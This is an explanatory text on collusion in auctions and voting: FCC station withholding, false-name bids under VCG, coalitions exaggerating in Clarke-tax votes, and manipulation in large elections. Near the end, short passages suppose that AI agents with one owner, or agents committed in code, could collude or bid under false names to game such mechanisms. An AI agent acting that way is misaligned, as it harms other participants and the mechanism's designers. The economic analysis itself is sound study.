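If the phone companies did not offer enough to pay the stations, the FCC cleared fewer frequencies and let the prices it offered stations fall further. It began with a target of 126 megahertz, for which the stations wanted $86.4 billion and the phone companies offered $23.1 billion. After three reductions it settled on 84 megahertz and bought out or moved 175 stations.

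### Why a single station should bid honestly

Suppose a station is worth $30 million to its owner as a business. The owner should stay in the auction until the offer falls below $30 million and then leave. Staying in until then is safe because the owner can still leave when the offer drops, and leaving earlier gives up a possible profit. Staying in any longer risks a sale at a loss.

Milgrom and Segal point out that owners can see more easily in the clock auction than in a sealed second-price auction that honest bidding is best. An owner who bids honestly never loses money, and one who departs from honest bidding can at best break even from that point on. The owner only has to know that offers never rise and that leaving is always possible, and doesn't need to understand the software or trust the FCC's pricing. In laboratory experiments, people bid their true value in open ascending auctions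 but often fail to in sealed second-price ones.

The same reasoning covers groups. Suppose several owners with one station each agree to bid dishonestly, and consider the first of them to depart from honest bidding. Until then, the auction runs as it would if they were all honest. The owner then either leaves at a price no lower than the station's value and gets nothing, or stays when the price is below that value and can at best break even by leaving later. The owner would have done at least as well by bidding honestly. Every group therefore has a member who doesn't gain, so the auction is weakly group strategy-proof.

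The VCG mechanism lacks this property, since its participants can lie to improve each other's payments. It was also impractical for an auction with about 2,000 stations, because a 1% error in one of the totals behind a VCG payment would have changed that payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

The clock auction is not *strongly* group strategy-proof, because a station that would withdraw anyway can withdraw early and freeze another station at a higher price. If the stations have separate owners, the owner of the withdrawing station would normally need a side payment to make this worthwhile, as in a single-item second-price auction.

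### One owner with two stations

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-station example to show the effect of shared ownership. Each station has a broadcast volume of 1, and only one can stay on the air. Firm 1 owns two stations, worth 100 and 300, and firm 2 owns one worth 500.

| | Firm 1 bids honestly | Firm 1 withholds the station worth 300 |
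|---|---|---|
| Station that stays on the air | the one worth 500 | the one worth 300 |
| Price of each station sold | 500 | 900 |
| Firm 1's gain | 400 + 200 = 600 | 800 |
| Firm 2's gain | 0 | 400 |
| FCC's bill | 1,000 | 1,800 |

Under honest bidding, firm 2 withdraws when the price falls to 500 and takes the last channel, so firm 1 sells both its stations at that price. If firm 1 instead keeps its station worth 300 out of the auction from the start, that station takes the channel and the prices for the other two freeze at 900. Firm 1 gains 200 more than under honest bidding, counting the value of the station it keeps, and firm 2 also profits without having agreed to anything.

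This is consistent with Milgrom and Segal's proof that at least one member of a colluding group doesn't gain. Here that member is the station worth 300, which loses a profit of 200. If it had a separate owner, that owner would want at least 200 in compensation from the owner of the station worth 100, whose profit rises by 400. Firm 1 owns both stations, so the gain and the loss are both its own and no payment is needed.

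Withholding is not always worthwhile. Suppose an owner has one station to sell, with volume φ₁, and another that it might withhold, with volume φ₃ and value v₃. Both would freeze at a base price of s under honest bidding. If withholding one station freezes the other at 900, it pays when

(900 − s)φ₁ > sφ₃ − v₃.

The left side is the extra revenue from the station the owner sells, and the right side is the profit it forgoes by withholding the other. In the example, the extra revenue is 400 and the forgone profit is 200. The owner therefore gains most by withholding a station that has a low volume or earns a good profit on the air, and selling one with a high volume.

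### How much the owners could gain

The 1,670 stations that Doraszelski and colleagues studied had 482 owners in 2015, and 180 of those owners held more than one station. In 124 of 202 local markets, at least two stations had the same owner. FCC rules limited how many stations a company could own in one market, but the FCC wrote them to protect advertisers and exempted many small and non-commercial stations.

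Three private equity firms attracted particular suspicion. They bought 48 stations before the auction, sold 19 of them to the FCC, and resold another 26 soon afterwards at a loss. One of the firms, NRJ, received $640 million for seven stations, having paid $245 million for all fifteen it bought. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that pure speculators would have sold more of their stations in the auction. But in their simulations, the three firms sell about 19 stations whether owners bid honestly or strategically, so the number sold is weak evidence of withholding. These firms also held only 4% of the stations that belonged to chains, and most shared ownership was much older than the auction.

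To measure the effect of shared ownership, the economists first estimated each station's value from advertising revenue, industry accounts and past sales. They then simulated the auction one local market at a time, with 100 random draws of the stations' values. Owners of a single station bid honestly, while an owner of several in the same market could bid each one honestly or withhold it. For each draw, they searched for every combination of choices in which no owner would gain by changing only its own. This took over five million simulated auctions for each target.

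| Target | Payouts if all bid honestly | Payouts with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 megahertz | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 megahertz | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

The effect is smaller at the lower target because the FCC buys fewer stations, and the next station in line costs little more than the last one it needs.

Of the 498 stations that shared an owner within their local market, owners had to withhold only about 39 at the higher target and 29 at the lower one to raise prices. Owners of a single station withheld nothing, yet gained almost as much in percentage terms as the owners who withheld. In one simulated outcome for Philadelphia, NRJ gave up a profit of $41 million on one station and made an extra $52 million on another, for a net gain of $11 million. The FCC's bill for the city rose by $539 million because the prices of several other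 stations also rose. An owner may therefore profit from withholding even when it costs the buyer many times what the owner gains.

These are estimates of what owners could have gained. The model predicts payouts of $2.8 billion at the final target, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Much of the gap arose because the simulations included every eligible station, while only 54% took part. With the actual participants, predicted payouts rise to $4.8 billion. Withholding then adds about $420 million, a larger increase in dollars but a smaller one in percentage terms, at 9.8%. The simulations also exclude the possibility that owners withhold a station in one city to raise prices in a nearby city. Allowing NRJ to do this with a single station in Harrisburg raised Philadelphia's payouts by a further 6.3%.

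Most of the harm is a transfer from taxpayers to station owners. For a given target, the FCC buys mostly the same stations as it would under honest bidding, and their total value hardly changes.

### A rule for owners of several stations

Milgrom and Segal knew that their guarantee covered only bidders with one station to sell. They wanted an auction simple enough to attract the small broadcasters the FCC needed, and they expected most of those broadcasters to sell at most one station in any market. Investors bought up groups of stations after the design was largely complete.

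Doraszelski and colleagues propose a small change that would require an owner who withholds a station to also withhold all its stations with a higher broadcast volume. The owner could then no longer withhold a minor station to raise the price of a major one. In the simulations, the change cut the increase in payouts from 42.4% to 4.6% at the higher target and from 13.5% to 3.9% at the lower one. The economists do not address whether the FCC could legally impose such a rule.

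The FCC could also have made stations easier to replace by letting each one lose more of its audience to new interference. It set the limit at 0.5%. In simulations for Philadelphia, raising the limit to 2% or 10% lowered both the total bill and the gain from withholding, because more combinations of stations could share the remaining channels.

The restriction on withholding works only if the auctioneer knows which stations share an owner. The FCC knew this because it issues the licences, but an online auctioneer who sees only account names may not know which accounts share an owner.

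### Bidding under false names

A single buyer can exploit VCG by bidding through several accounts. For example, two items, A and B, are for sale, and bidders may bid for single items or for the pair. A rival values the pair at 10 and either item alone at nothing. The buyer values the pair at 6. If both bid honestly, the rival wins and pays 6.

Now suppose the buyer enters under two names, X and Y. X bids 10 for A, and Y bids 10 for B. Their bids total 20, which beats the rival's 10, so each name wins its item. The payments are as follows:

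- Without X, the others could have had a total value of 10, either by giving both items to the rival or by giving B to Y. With X present, Y still gets B, which it claims to value at 10. X therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0.
- Without Y, the others could likewise have had 10, and with Y present X gets A at a claimed value of 10. Y also pays 0.

The buyer gets both items for nothing and gains 6. The seller loses 6 in revenue, the rival loses a profit of 4, and the pair goes to the person who values it less. Each false bid makes the other name appear to impose no loss on anyone, so that name pays nothing. More generally, if each name bids x, where x is between 5 and 10, each pays 10 − x, so the buyer pays 20 − 2x in total, which is less than 6 whenever x is above 7.

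The trick carries some risk when it involves bidding more than the items are worth. If another bidder unexpectedly offers 9 for A alone, X has to pay 9 and the buyer loses 3. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) shows that if all bidders avoid such risks, VCG still gives the items to those who value them most.

But a bidder can profit from false names without exaggerating any value. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which a buyer values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12. Under one name, the buyer wins the pair and pays 12. Under two names, each bidding 7 for one item, the buyer pays 12 − 7 = 5 for each item, or 10 in total. The items still go to the bidder who values them most, so only the seller is worse off.

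### What false-name-proof rules give up

Yokoo and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if each bidder's best choice, whatever the others do, is to bid honestly under a single name. They prove that no such rule for package auctions can always give the items to those who value them most. The argument has three steps, shown here with numbers:

1. One buyer wants only A and values it at 10, another wants only B and values it at 10, and a rival values the pair at 12. An efficient rule gives the single items to the two buyers. The buyer of A would still win with any value above 2, so the rule can't charge it more than 2, or it would understate its value. The same is true of the buyer of B.
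2. Replace these two buyers with one who values each item at 10 and the pair at 20. This buyer could pose as the two buyers in step 1 and pay at most 4. A false-name-proof rule therefore can't charge it more than 4 for the pair.
3. Now suppose the buyer values each item at only 5 and the pair at 10. The rival should win, with 12. But the buyer can claim the values from step 2, win the pair for at most 4, and gain at least 6. Honest bidding is no longer its best choice.

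The simplest false-name-proof rule always sells everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. A bidder then gains nothing from using a second name, but the bundle is wasteful if different people want different items. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol against False-name Bids* (2002), Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara propose a more flexible rule, the Leveled Division Set protocol, which uses reserve prices to decide whether to sell items together or separately.

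Suppose items A and B each have a reserve price of 50. If no bidder values the pair at 100 or more, the seller offers the items separately. If exactly one bidder does, that bidder chooses between the pair and what it would have won in separate sales, and nobody else gets anything. If two or more do, the seller sells the pair as a bundle. In the examples below, bidder 1 values A at 80, bidder 2 values B at 80, and bidder 3 values A at 60. The best possible total value is 160 in every example.

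| Bidder 1's value for the pair | Bidder 2's value for the pair | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | Bidder 1 buys A for 60, bidder 2 buys B for 50 | 160 |
| 110 | 80 | Bidder 1 buys A for 60, B stays unsold | 80 |
| 110 | 105 | Bidder 1 buys both for 105 | 110 |

A bidder who collects A and B under separate names pays at least the reserve for each, or 100 in total. It could have bought the pair for 100 under one name, so using a second name gains it nothing. In the middle case, the seller leaves B unsold even though bidder 2 would pay 50 for it, because otherwise a bidder 2 who valued the pair at 105 would claim to value it at only 80 in order to buy B for 50.

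In simulations with ten bidders, always selling the bundle achieved about 93% of the best possible total value when half the bidders wanted only one item, and about 84% when 70% did. The more flexible rule did better if the seller chose suitable reserve prices. The worst case gets much worse as the number of items grows. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is one fifth for nine items.

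Sellers don't always have to accept these losses, because VCG itself is sometimes false-name-proof. Yokoo and colleagues show that it is if a new bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. One example is an auction of identical items in which nobody values an extra item more than the previous one. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder can't gain from false names, whatever the bidder's own values, if an extra item is worth less to its rivals as a group the more items they already have. The rival who wants only the pair violates this condition, because A is worth nothing to that bidder without B.

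Protection against false names and protection against groups don't imply each other. Yokoo and colleagues give an example in which VCG is false-name-proof but two real bidders can both gain by understating their values. A lottery among everyone who accepts a posted price is strongly group strategy-proof, but a bidder can improve its chances by entering several times.

### Owners of many AI agents

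An owner of AI agents can have several that each have something real to buy or sell, as the television chains did with their stations, or can register extra agents purely as false names. In either case, a guarantee that no single agent can gain by manipulating the mechanism does not extend to the owner, who cares only about the agents' combined profit and can let one lose so that the others gain more.

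A market designer who knows who owns which agent can impose rules on owners, such as the proposed restriction on withholding stations. Without that knowledge, the designer can sometimes give an owner a reason to bid openly as a single bidder. In the VCG auction of two identical items from the previous section, a ring with values of 100 and 60 earned 90 by withholding its lower bid, and the seller received 20. An owner of two agents that can each bid for only one item can do the same. If the owner can instead submit one bid for both items, VCG charges it 60, which is what the two outsiders, with values of 50 and 10, would have gained from the items. The seller then receives 60 and the owner earns 100 instead of 90, so the owner has no reason to disguise itself as separate bidders.

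This solution fails when some bidders need a combination of items, such as processors and the network capacity to connect them, because false names can then be profitable again. The designer must either find out who owns the agents or use a false-name-proof rule and accept that some items will go to the wrong bidder or stay unsold.

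## A vote on a public project with a tax on decisive voters

Bidders in a ring compete for something that only some of them can have, so the winners usually have to compensate the others. With a public project such as a bridge, everyone gets it or nobody does, so all the voters who want it gain when it goes ahead. The VCG mechanism can decide such projects, and it gives each voter acting alone a good reason to be honest. But if the mechanism accepts reports of any size, two voters who want the same outcome can nearly always get it by both exaggerating how much they want it, without either paying the other.

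### The pivotal mechanism

For a yes-or-no decision, economists call the VCG mechanism with Clarke's choice of hᵢ the pivotal mechanism, and they call its payment the Clarke tax. Each voter i reports how much the project is worth to them after they pay their share of its cost. This amount, wᵢ, is negative for opponents. Let S be the sum of all the reports and S₋ᵢ the sum without voter i's report. The project goes ahead if S is zero or more. Voter i is pivotal if leaving out wᵢ would reverse the decision. A pivotal voter pays a tax equal to the absolute value of S₋ᵢ, and everyone else pays no tax.

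Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example with two options, A and B. Voters 1 and 3 would pay $30 and $40 to have A, and voter 2 would pay $60 to have B. With support for A as a positive number, the taxes are as follows:

| Voter | Report | Sum of the other reports | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | −20 | $20 |
| 2 | −60 | +70 | none |
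| 3 | +40 | −30 | $30 |

The reports add up to +10, so A wins. Without voter 1, B would have won by 20, so voter 1 pays $20 for reversing that result. Voter 2 pays nothing because their report doesn't change the result.

A voter in this mechanism can accept the others' decision for free or reverse it by paying a tax equal to the others' net loss. An honest report reverses the decision exactly when doing so is worth more to the voter than the tax. If voter 2 claimed to value B at $100, B would win, but voter 2 would pay $70 for a result worth $60 to them.

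The community can't share the tax revenue among the voters, because each voter would then have a reason to push up the others' taxes. Tideman and Tullock suggest wasting the money or giving it to outsiders, although they think an equal refund would do little harm with more than about 100 voters. They also admit that this process, like every other voting method they knew of, can be exploited by coalitions, but they suspect it is less vulnerable than most.

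### Two voters who exaggerate

*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) shows how little a coalition needs to manipulate the vote. Suppose three voters value a project at −3, +1 and +1. If all three report honestly, the values sum to −1 and the project fails. The first voter is decisive and pays a tax of 2 for stopping it.

If the two supporters each report +3 instead, the sum is +3 and the project goes ahead. Removing either supporter's report leaves a sum of 0, which is still enough for approval, so neither is pivotal. Each gets a project worth 1 and pays nothing. The first voter, who was 2 worse off after paying the tax, is now 3 worse off.

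The plan can go wrong if the supporters misjudge the opposition. If the first voter reports −5, the reports sum to +1 and the project still passes, but removing either supporter's report alone would make the sum −2. Each supporter therefore pays a tax of 2 for a project worth 1.

More generally, suppose the two supporters each report w and the opposition adds up to x. There are four cases:

- If x is at most w, the project passes and they pay nothing.
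- If x is between w and w + 1, it passes and each pays less than the project is worth.
- If x is between w + 1 and 2w, it passes and each pays too much.
- If x is above 2w, it fails and they pay nothing.

With reports of 3, the supporters lose money when the opposition is between 4 and 6. With reports of 1,000, they lose money only when it is between 1,001 and 2,000. Green and Laffont write that a larger exaggeration makes the project more likely to pass but exposes the pair to more risk if they have guessed wrong. Reporting 1,000 is safer than reporting 3, though, if nobody thinks the opposition could reach 1,000.

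### No efficient rule resists coalitions

Two theorems show that changing the tax can't solve the problem if the rule is efficient, meaning that it approves the project exactly when the total reported value is zero or more. Green and Laffont, and independently Bennett and Conn (1977) in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*, proved that no efficient rule makes honesty the best choice for every coalition. Green and Laffont then proved the stronger result that, for any given coalition size of two or more, no efficient rule that is strategy-proof for individuals also resists every coalition of that size. A designer therefore can't protect such a rule against all groups of ten, even by leaving pairs free to cheat. In both theorems, a coalition's payoff is the total of its members' payoffs, which allows for side payments.

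For a pair, the proof needs only a few numbers:

1. An earlier theorem of Green and Laffont shows that every efficient, strategy-proof rule is a VCG mechanism. If the project passes, voter 1 receives the others' total reported value plus a term h₁ that doesn't depend on voter 1's own report. If it fails, voter 1 receives only h₁. A negative receipt is a tax.
2. Suppose everyone outside the pair reports 0. Then h₁ depends only on w₂, and h₂ only on w₁. The pair together receives h₁(w₂) + h₂(w₁) if the project fails, and w₁ + w₂ more than that if it passes.
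3. For the pair to have no reason to lie, the rule must treat it like a single voter, who pays only for the outsiders' loss. The outsiders lose nothing here, so the pair must receive the same amount, K, whatever it reports.
4. The project fails if the pair reports (1, −2), (−2, 1) or (−2, −2). So h₁(−2) + h₂(1), h₁(1) + h₂(−2) and h₁(−2) + h₂(−2) all equal K. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives h₁(1) + h₂(1) = K.
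5. If the pair reports (1, 1), the project passes, and the pair receives K + 2. This contradicts step 3.

The extra 2 arises because the rule credits each member with the other's reported value, which is also why both members gain by exaggerating together. For larger coalitions, Green and Laffont use the same kind of cancellation over many more combinations of reports.

If the designer knows who is colluding, it can easily fix the problem by treating each coalition as one voter. The two supporters in the example would then pay a joint tax of 3 for a project worth 2 to them. This is the same as letting an owner of several bidding agents bid openly as one bidder, and it fails in the same way when the designer doesn't know who belongs together.

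The other option is to give up efficiency. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2016) shows that if a rule has to resist coalitions as well as individuals under the paper's demanding robustness conditions, its decision can depend only on the shares of people who favour each level of provision, not on how strongly they feel. In the three-voter example, a majority vote would approve the project by two to one although its total value is −1, and the supporters would not have to collude.

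### Green and Laffont's large-population theorem

Green and Laffont go on to argue that small coalitions stop mattering in a large population. They assume that:

- the values of the N voters come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- the n members of a coalition believe that everyone else's reports add up to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation √N
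- the coalition can make its members stick to the plan, which the two economists regard as the most pessimistic assumption.

Their theorem covers coalitions with fewer than N^(1/6 − δ) members, where N is the population size and δ is any positive number. For any fixed amount, the chance that the population contains such a coalition able to give each member an expected gain above that amount goes to zero as N grows. The paper's introduction mentions the square root of the population size, but the proof and the conclusion give the sixth root. In a population of one million, the square root would allow coalitions of about 1,000 members, while the sixth root allows fewer than ten.

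The argument begins with how a coalition should exaggerate. Green and Laffont show that its members should all send the same report, and they calculate that in a large population this report should be close to the coalition's total value, V. Two members who each value the project at 1 would each report 2. For small exaggerations the calculation is simple, because the others' total is about equally likely to fall anywhere near zero. If all n members have the same value v, each gains approximately

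(n − 1)²v² / (2√(2πN)).

Tideman and Tullock had found the same squared term for decisions about how much of a public good to buy. A member of a coalition of ten gains 81 times as much as a member of a coalition of two.

To cover members with different values, Green and Laffont use a looser bound on each member's gain, of the order of nV²/√N. V can't exceed n times the highest value in the population, which grows more slowly than any power of N when values are normally distributed. Each member's gain is therefore at most roughly n³/√N, which approaches zero as N grows if n grows more slowly than the sixth root of N.

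### Larger exaggerations

The weak point is the calculation of the best report. Green and Laffont look for a report at which a slight change in either direction would make no difference. This finds a peak in the coalition's expected payoff, but there may be higher ground further away. The table shows what happens to two members who each value the project at 1, in a population of about 10,000, where the others' reports have a standard deviation of 100:

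| Each member's report | Chance the project passes | Expected tax per member | Expected gain per member over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 50.8% | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | 51.6% | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 3.5 | −3.2 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 5.2 | −4.7 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 0.84 | −0.35 |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | practically 0 | 0.49 |

A report of 1,000 earns each member about 250 times as much as the report of 2 that Green and Laffont recommend. The report of 2 earns 0.002, which is more than a report of 1 or 50 earns. At 1,000, neither member pays anything unless the other voters' total falls more than ten standard deviations below zero, which will practically never happen.

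The pair can do just as well in a larger population by exaggerating more. With a million voters the standard deviation is 1,000, so each can report 10,000. Each member's gain stays close to half of what the project is worth to that member, however large N becomes. The theorem is therefore wrong as stated, even for coalitions of two. It holds only if coalitions keep their exaggerations modest.

The collusion harms the other voters far more than it benefits the pair. When the others oppose the project, honest reporting would stop it, but the pair forces it through. In the example, this lowers the value that the other voters get from the decision by an average of about 40, while the pair gains about 1 in total.

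The theorem appears to have no published correction, but *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) reaches the opposite conclusion about the mechanism. If reports have no upper limit, any two voters can send extreme reports in the same direction and expect to pay almost nothing, even without knowing what the others will report. Weyl adds that anyone who can pretend to be two voters can do this alone. He considers this vulnerability perhaps the most severe of several defects, and notes that communities have almost never used VCG for collective decisions.

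Two practical obstacles remain. One is that voters may have to deposit the full amount they report, because the tax doesn't deter someone who can't pay it. A poor voter then couldn't report 1,000, but in the example, a deposit of 300 from each member would be enough, and they would get it all back more than 99.8% of the time.

The other obstacle is a rival coalition. The figures in the table assume that everyone outside the pair is honest. If an opposing pair reports −1,500 each against the first pair's 1,000 each, the project fails, and each opponent pays a tax of about 500 to stop a project that may have cost them only 1. The risk of facing another coalition may deter exaggeration better than ordinary opposition does, but it offers no protection if only one side is organised.

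### Making exaggeration harder

Capping reports restores much of Green and Laffont's result. Suppose the mechanism accepts only reports between −3 and +3. It remains strategy-proof for individuals, because a voter whose value is outside this range can do no better than report the nearest limit.

Take ten members who each value the project at 1. By reporting 3 each, they raise their total from 10 to 30, which changes the decision only if the others' total is between −30 and −10. With a standard deviation of 100, the chance of this is

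Φ(−0.1) − Φ(−0.3) ≈ 0.460 − 0.382 = 0.078,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable falls below z standard deviations from its mean. The coalition changes the decision about 8% of the time, and after taxes each member expects to gain about 0.06. If the population grows to a million, the same ten members change the decision only 0.8% of the time, and it takes 100 members to get back to 8%. More generally, a coalition of n members who value the project at v and report a cap of c changes the decision with a probability of at most n(c − v)/√(2πN). To keep its influence, the coalition has to grow with the square root of the population, a threshold that also appears in large elections. A cap therefore gives more protection than the theorem promised, since coalitions below the square root lose their power and not only those below the sixth root.

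Weyl objects that a cap either sacrifices efficiency or leaves the mechanism open to slightly larger groups. Suppose three voters value a project at −5, +2 and +2. The project should fail, but with a cap of 3 the first voter's objection counts for only −3 and it passes. If values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about 27 voters in 10,000 have values above 3 or below −3, so a cap loses little efficiency. The loss is much larger if a few people stand to lose their homes and everyone else cares only slightly. A cap also does nothing to stop small groups. Green and Laffont's two supporters reported exactly 3 each, so a cap of 3 would not have stopped them.

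Under quadratic voting, the system that Weyl favours, voters buy as many votes as they like, and the price is the square of the number bought. Someone who casts 1,000 votes pays for them whatever the others do, whereas a voter who reports 1,000 in the pivotal mechanism pays only if pivotal. Weyl's approximate calculations suggest that in a population the size of California's, with some very strong preferences, three to seven of the most extreme voters could still collude successfully if they could enforce their plan. Weyl concedes that this is hardly better than the two VCG requires. If members are free to defect and one side has a clear advantage, however, the coalition would need nearly 100 members, and the authorities might well notice a group of that size.

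### Members who might defect

Green and Laffont defend the pivotal mechanism in a similar way. They argue that large coalitions have free-rider problems of their own, that they are hard to enforce, and that the authorities can infiltrate them. If a coalition can't enforce its plan, its members decide as individuals, and each does best by reporting honestly.

This defence works well against modest exaggeration. Suppose the two members in the table agree to report 2 each. If one secretly reports 1 instead, its expected gain doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. Its partner has the same incentive, so the plan fails without enforcement, as the two-voter pact did in the quota vote.

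Wagner and Meir (2023), in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, turn this reasoning into a formal guarantee. In their mechanism, the members of a community decide together how much tax everyone should pay and how to divide the budget among services such as schools and parks. It works like this:

1. Each member reports a preferred tax and a preferred division of the budget.
2. From this report, the mechanism works out how much the member values each service compared with money, using assumed formulas for how benefits level off as spending rises.
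3. It chooses the tax and division with the highest total value.
4. It charges each member an additional VCG-style payment, adjusted for the fact that losing money may hurt some people more than others.

Coalitions can still gain by lying in this mechanism. But Wagner and Meir prove that it is "one step coalition-proof", which means that in any coalition with a profitable joint lie, at least one member would do better by changing its report while the others keep to the plan. In fact this is true of every member who lies, because the chosen budget depends on the average of everyone's preferences, so any lie changes it and leaves the liar strictly worse off than an honest report would. The proof assumes that people want some spending on every service, or a similar condition. Honest reporting is therefore also a coalition-proof equilibrium in the sense of Bernheim and colleagues.

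How much this deters a coalition depends on how much its members would lose by keeping to the plan. Wagner and Meir also show that, if benefits depend on spending per head, the additional payments shrink towards zero in a large community. Each report then has very little effect on the budget, so a member presumably loses very little by keeping to a dishonest plan, but a small coalition also gains little from such a plan.

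The yes-or-no vote lacks this protection, because most changes to a single report don't change the decision. In Green and Laffont's example, a supporter who goes back to reporting 1 while the other keeps reporting 3 still gets the project for free. Neither supporter gains by defecting, so the agreement is self-enforcing. The same is very nearly true of two voters who each report 1,000 in a large population. Weyl shows that sufficiently extreme reports make the possible gain from defecting arbitrarily small.

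The members still have to trust each other, because a defector can hurt its partner badly without gaining anything. If one member reports 1,000 and its partner reports honestly, the first member pays a tax almost half the time and loses about 39 on average. The expected gain from colluding is 0.49, so a member should join only if it is nearly 99% sure that its partner will follow through. Human strangers casting secret ballots could rarely be that confident. Adding a third member solves most of the problem, because if one defects, the other two still protect each other from the tax.

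AI agents may gain this confidence more easily. One owner can control both reports, and agents with different owners could commit themselves in code. Copies of the same model that exaggerated without an agreement would still take the risk, because a copy that exaggerated alone would expose its owner to a large tax. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) proposes VCG-style rewards for combining several AI models' predictions and proves that honesty is best for each model separately. The proof does not settle what two models with the same owner could do.

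## An election with thousands of voters

The two voters who forced through the public project could claim any value they liked, but an ordinary ballot counts each voter once, however strongly they feel, so a coalition can gain power only by recruiting members. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still applies if three or more candidates can win, but it doesn't establish how often a lone voter could gain by lying. A lone voter rarely can in a large electorate, and a coalition's chances depend on how its size compares with the square root of the number of voters.

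### Infinite populations

One way around the theorem is to imagine a population without end. Pazner and Wesley (1977), in *Stability of social choices in infinitely large societies*, proved that with infinitely many voters there is a rule that resists every coalition and isn't a dictatorship. It relies on a list of "decisive" groups with four properties:

- No finite group is decisive.
- Any group that contains a decisive group is itself decisive.
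- The overlap of two decisive groups is decisive.
- If a group isn't decisive, then everyone outside it forms a decisive group.

The rule elects the candidate whose first-choice supporters form a decisive group. With a finite number of candidates, there is always exactly one such candidate. Suppose it is x, and a coalition would prefer y. Nobody who ranks x first would join the coalition, so x's supporters all still vote for x. Because they form a decisive group, x still wins.

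Nobody could run an election this way. *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function* (Mihara, 2001) explains that the proof shows such a list exists without producing one, and that it relies on an axiom that doesn't follow from the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. The rule is also far from democratic. If we divide the population into a million groups, exactly one of them is decisive, which means its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. In a finite population we can keep dividing until each group has one member, so the rule is a dictatorship.

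Mihara constructs an explicit version by considering only groups that someone could describe in words. The construction goes through these groups one at a time and makes a group decisive if infinitely many voters belong to it and to every group already chosen. A very small part of the population can still decide the result. Mihara also suggests treating each "voter" as one person in one possible state of the world, so that a few people make up infinitely many voters. One person could then form a coalition alone, much like an owner of many agents.

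### One voter in a large electorate

Prasanta Pattanaik conjectured soon after the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that a lone voter would have fewer chances to manipulate as the electorate grew. In *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies* (1978), Pazner and Wesley confirmed this for plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In 1979 Bezalel Peleg extended the result to a broad family of rules that add up points, and noted that it also holds for coalitions whose size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters.

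Arkadii Slinko then worked out how quickly the chance falls. With n voters whose rankings are random and independent, the share of elections that a lone voter can manipulate is at most of order 1/√n under the classical voting rules, and exactly of that order under plurality. In *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, Baharad and Neeman (2002) studied the Borda rule, which gives three candidates 2, 1 and 0 points on each ballot. They calculated that a lone voter could manipulate 22.5% of elections with seven voters and 7.9% with 51. They argue that in large groups, lying would be pointless if working out how to lie took even a little effort. It may take a software agent very little effort, but the agent would still seldom find an opportunity.

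*The Geometry of Manipulation* proves that no rule that treats all candidates alike and isn't close to a dictatorship can make these opportunities exponentially rare as the number of voters grows. With n voters and q ≥ 4 candidates, the share of elections that someone can manipulate is at least ε²/(10⁴n³q³⁰), where ε measures the rule's distance from a dictatorship. For 10,000 voters and four candidates, this minimum is below one in 10³⁴, so it is of little practical use.

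Another approach is to add randomness to the voting rule. *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, by Núñez and Pivato, shows that any ordinary voting rule has a randomised version that, in a large enough electorate, gives every voter a reason to be honest and almost always elects the same candidate as the original rule. This guarantee covers only voters acting alone, so a coalition may still be able to gain.

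### Ten thousand random votes

Suppose 10,000 voters choose between A, B and C by plurality. Each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, independently of the other voters. Voting theorists call this assumption "impartial culture".

If A wins and B comes second, A's supporters have no reason to lie, and B's supporters are already voting for B. Only C's supporters who prefer B to A, usually about 1,600 voters, can help B. Each one who switches to B cuts A's lead by one vote, so the coalition needs about as many members as there are votes in A's lead. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, prove that this is the smallest coalition that can manipulate a large plurality election of this kind.

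The chance that a small coalition can succeed follows in four steps:

1. Each ballot changes the gap between A and B by +1, −1 or 0, with equal probability. The variance is 2/3 per ballot, or about 6,667 for 10,000 ballots, so the gap has a standard deviation of √6,667 ≈ 82 votes.
2. For small k, the chance that A is exactly k votes ahead of B is therefore about 1/(82√(2π)), or 0.49%.
3. There are six ways to choose a first and a second from three candidates. When two candidates are almost level, the remaining one is equally likely to be above or below them, so only half of these close contests are for first place.
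4. The chance that the winner leads by exactly k votes is therefore about 6 × ½ × 0.49% ≈ 1.5%.

Each additional member lets the coalition overturn a lead that is one vote larger, which raises its chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. The gain per member shrinks as the coalition grows, because large leads are less common than small ones. A coalition of B members fails only if the winner is more than B votes ahead of both rivals, so the full formula is

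1 − 3 × Pr(U > B/82 and V > B/82),

where U and V are standard normal variables with a correlation of ½. The correlation arises because the winner's votes count towards both leads.

| Members | Chance that a coalition of this size can manipulate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

Forty voters are 0.4% of this electorate. With a million voters, the standard deviation is ten times as large, so a group needs 400 members to reach an even chance, but they make up only 0.04% of the electorate.

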